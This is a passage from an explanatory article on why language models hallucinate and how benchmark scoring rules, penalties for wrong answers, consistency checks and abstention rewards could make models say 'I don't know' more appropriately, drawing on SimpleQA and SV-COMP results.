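Two OpenAI models show how this affects a ranking. Kalai and colleagues tested both on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 factual questions.

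| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

By accuracy, o4-mini is the better model, even though more than three quarters of its replies are wrong. If each wrong answer loses L points, o4-mini scores 20.6 − 76.8L per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores 16.0 − 20.8L, so GPT-5-mini scores higher when L exceeds about 0.08. With a penalty of one point, both would score less than a model that never answers.

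Kalai and colleagues also give a statistical reason why models make things up before anyone grades them. They prove that a model trained to predict the next word in a large body of text will, roughly, produce errors at least twice as often as it would misjudge whether a given statement is valid. This implies that for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the model should get at least about 20% wrong if 20% of those in the training text occur only once.

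This bound says nothing about halting questions if "I don't know" is acceptable. Its exact form is

error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgement rate) − (valid replies)/(false replies) − δ,

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A halting question has two valid replies, the truth and "I don't know", and one false reply, so the formula subtracts 2. Since the misjudgement rate can't exceed 1, the right-hand side is never above zero. (For birthdays the formula subtracts very little, because there are 364 false dates for each true one.) A forced-answer model has only one valid reply to each question, and a separate theorem covers that case. With two options, such a model is wrong at least as often as the best judge of answers that one could build from the same type of model.

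The preprint concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for models with no training beyond word prediction, which seems to contradict the impossibility theorems. Its counterexample is a system that answers questions using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI likewise says in *Why language models hallucinate*, a shorter explanation for the public, that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, but that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer. Both statements agree with the mathematics of halting. The system with the calculator is sound, but it leaves infinitely many questions unanswered.

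### Stating the penalty in the question

SV-COMP's entrants know what a mistake costs before they submit anything. Kalai and colleagues want the same for language models, and propose adding the scoring rule to every question. For any desired confidence level t, the penalty for a wrong answer should be

L = t/(1 − t),

with one point for a correct answer and none for abstaining. Answering then pays exactly when the chance of being right is above t.

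| Confidence needed | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 94.1%, as in SV-COMP | 16 |

(The preprint prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% level, but its own formula gives 3, the value in the published article.)

On SimpleQA, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. They behaved as though they were more reliable than they were. But on SV-COMP, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored well despite a much harsher penalty, because they were right about nearly all the programs.

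Stating the penalty for a wrong answer makes a test less realistic. People who ask a chatbot about their code rarely say how confident it should be, so the model has to judge how much a mistake would matter. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and see a place for tests with hidden scoring rules that suit the context.

Developers' published guidelines don't settle the matter either. Kalai and colleagues point out that OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. The December 2025 version they cite attaches no numbers to this ranking, so very different scoring rules fit it. SV-COMP's rules fit it for certified answers, and under them a model should answer a halting question only if it is at least 94.1% sure. A rule that deducts a hundredth of a point for a mistake also fits, but under that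 rule the model needs to be only about 1% sure. The likelier of two answers always meets that threshold, so the model should never abstain. The ranking does rule out scoring by plain accuracy, which treats no answer and a wrong answer as equally bad.

Sultan and colleagues' prompt had the same weakness: it ranked the outcomes but didn't give their point values. GPT-5 might have abstained more often if the prompt had specified that one wrong "terminates" would cancel sixteen right ones. They didn't test a version with the point values.

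### What abstaining costs in useful answers

Kalai and colleagues also measured how many correct answers a model loses when it abstains more often. They had each model answer every question twice and judge whether its two answers agreed, and the system abstained if they didn't. This is a smaller version of the vote among ten samples. The percentages of wrong answers below follow from the scores they report with and without a penalty.

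| Model | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

With the check, GPT-5 gave 7 fewer correct answers and 30 fewer false ones per hundred questions. The result was less favourable for Gemini 3 Pro, which gave 10 fewer correct answers and 19 fewer false ones, so the check is worthwhile for that model only if a false answer does more than about half as much harm as a correct one does good. All four models were less accurate with the check, so a developer who cares only about accuracy would not adopt it.

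Part of this loss is avoidable, because some abstentions are mistakes too. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate network that uses the activity of the components they had identified to decide whether to answer or abstain. Its decisions were correct 12.2 percentage points more often than those based on the sign of Δ, and it made two and a half times fewer needless abstentions. It also worked on datasets it was not trained on, and the approach succeeded on larger models with 27 to 35 billion weights. Those models are still much smaller than the ones in Kalai and colleagues' experiment.

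Other researchers change how the model is trained. Ravikumar lists several groups that give separate rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so that the model can gain by declining to answer. According to Ravikumar, Yin and colleagues reduced invented tool calls by training on preferred replies, but the models became less useful. On an index by Jackson and colleagues that deducts one point for each wrong answer, only three of 36 models scored above zero, which is what a model that never answers would score.

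Ravikumar connects this to the "I don't know" function of Bastounis and colleagues and argues that models will acquire something like it only if benchmarks reward abstention. He adds that a model that abstains when its confidence is low does not compute that function, and that current models don't meet the theorem's assumptions. Better benchmarks could lead models to abstain more often and on more of the right questions, but they can't make abstention perfect.

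Training with three rewards would be straightforward for termination questions whose answers are known. A trainer could use the SV-COMP programs and give +1 for a right answer, 0 for "unknown" and −16 for a wrong one. The model could then learn which programs it tends to misjudge, without anyone having to label programs as unanswerable. This method fails for Antihydra because the trainer doesn't know which definite answer is wrong. The trainer could still choose to reward "I don't know" there, but would have to change that reward if someone found a proof.
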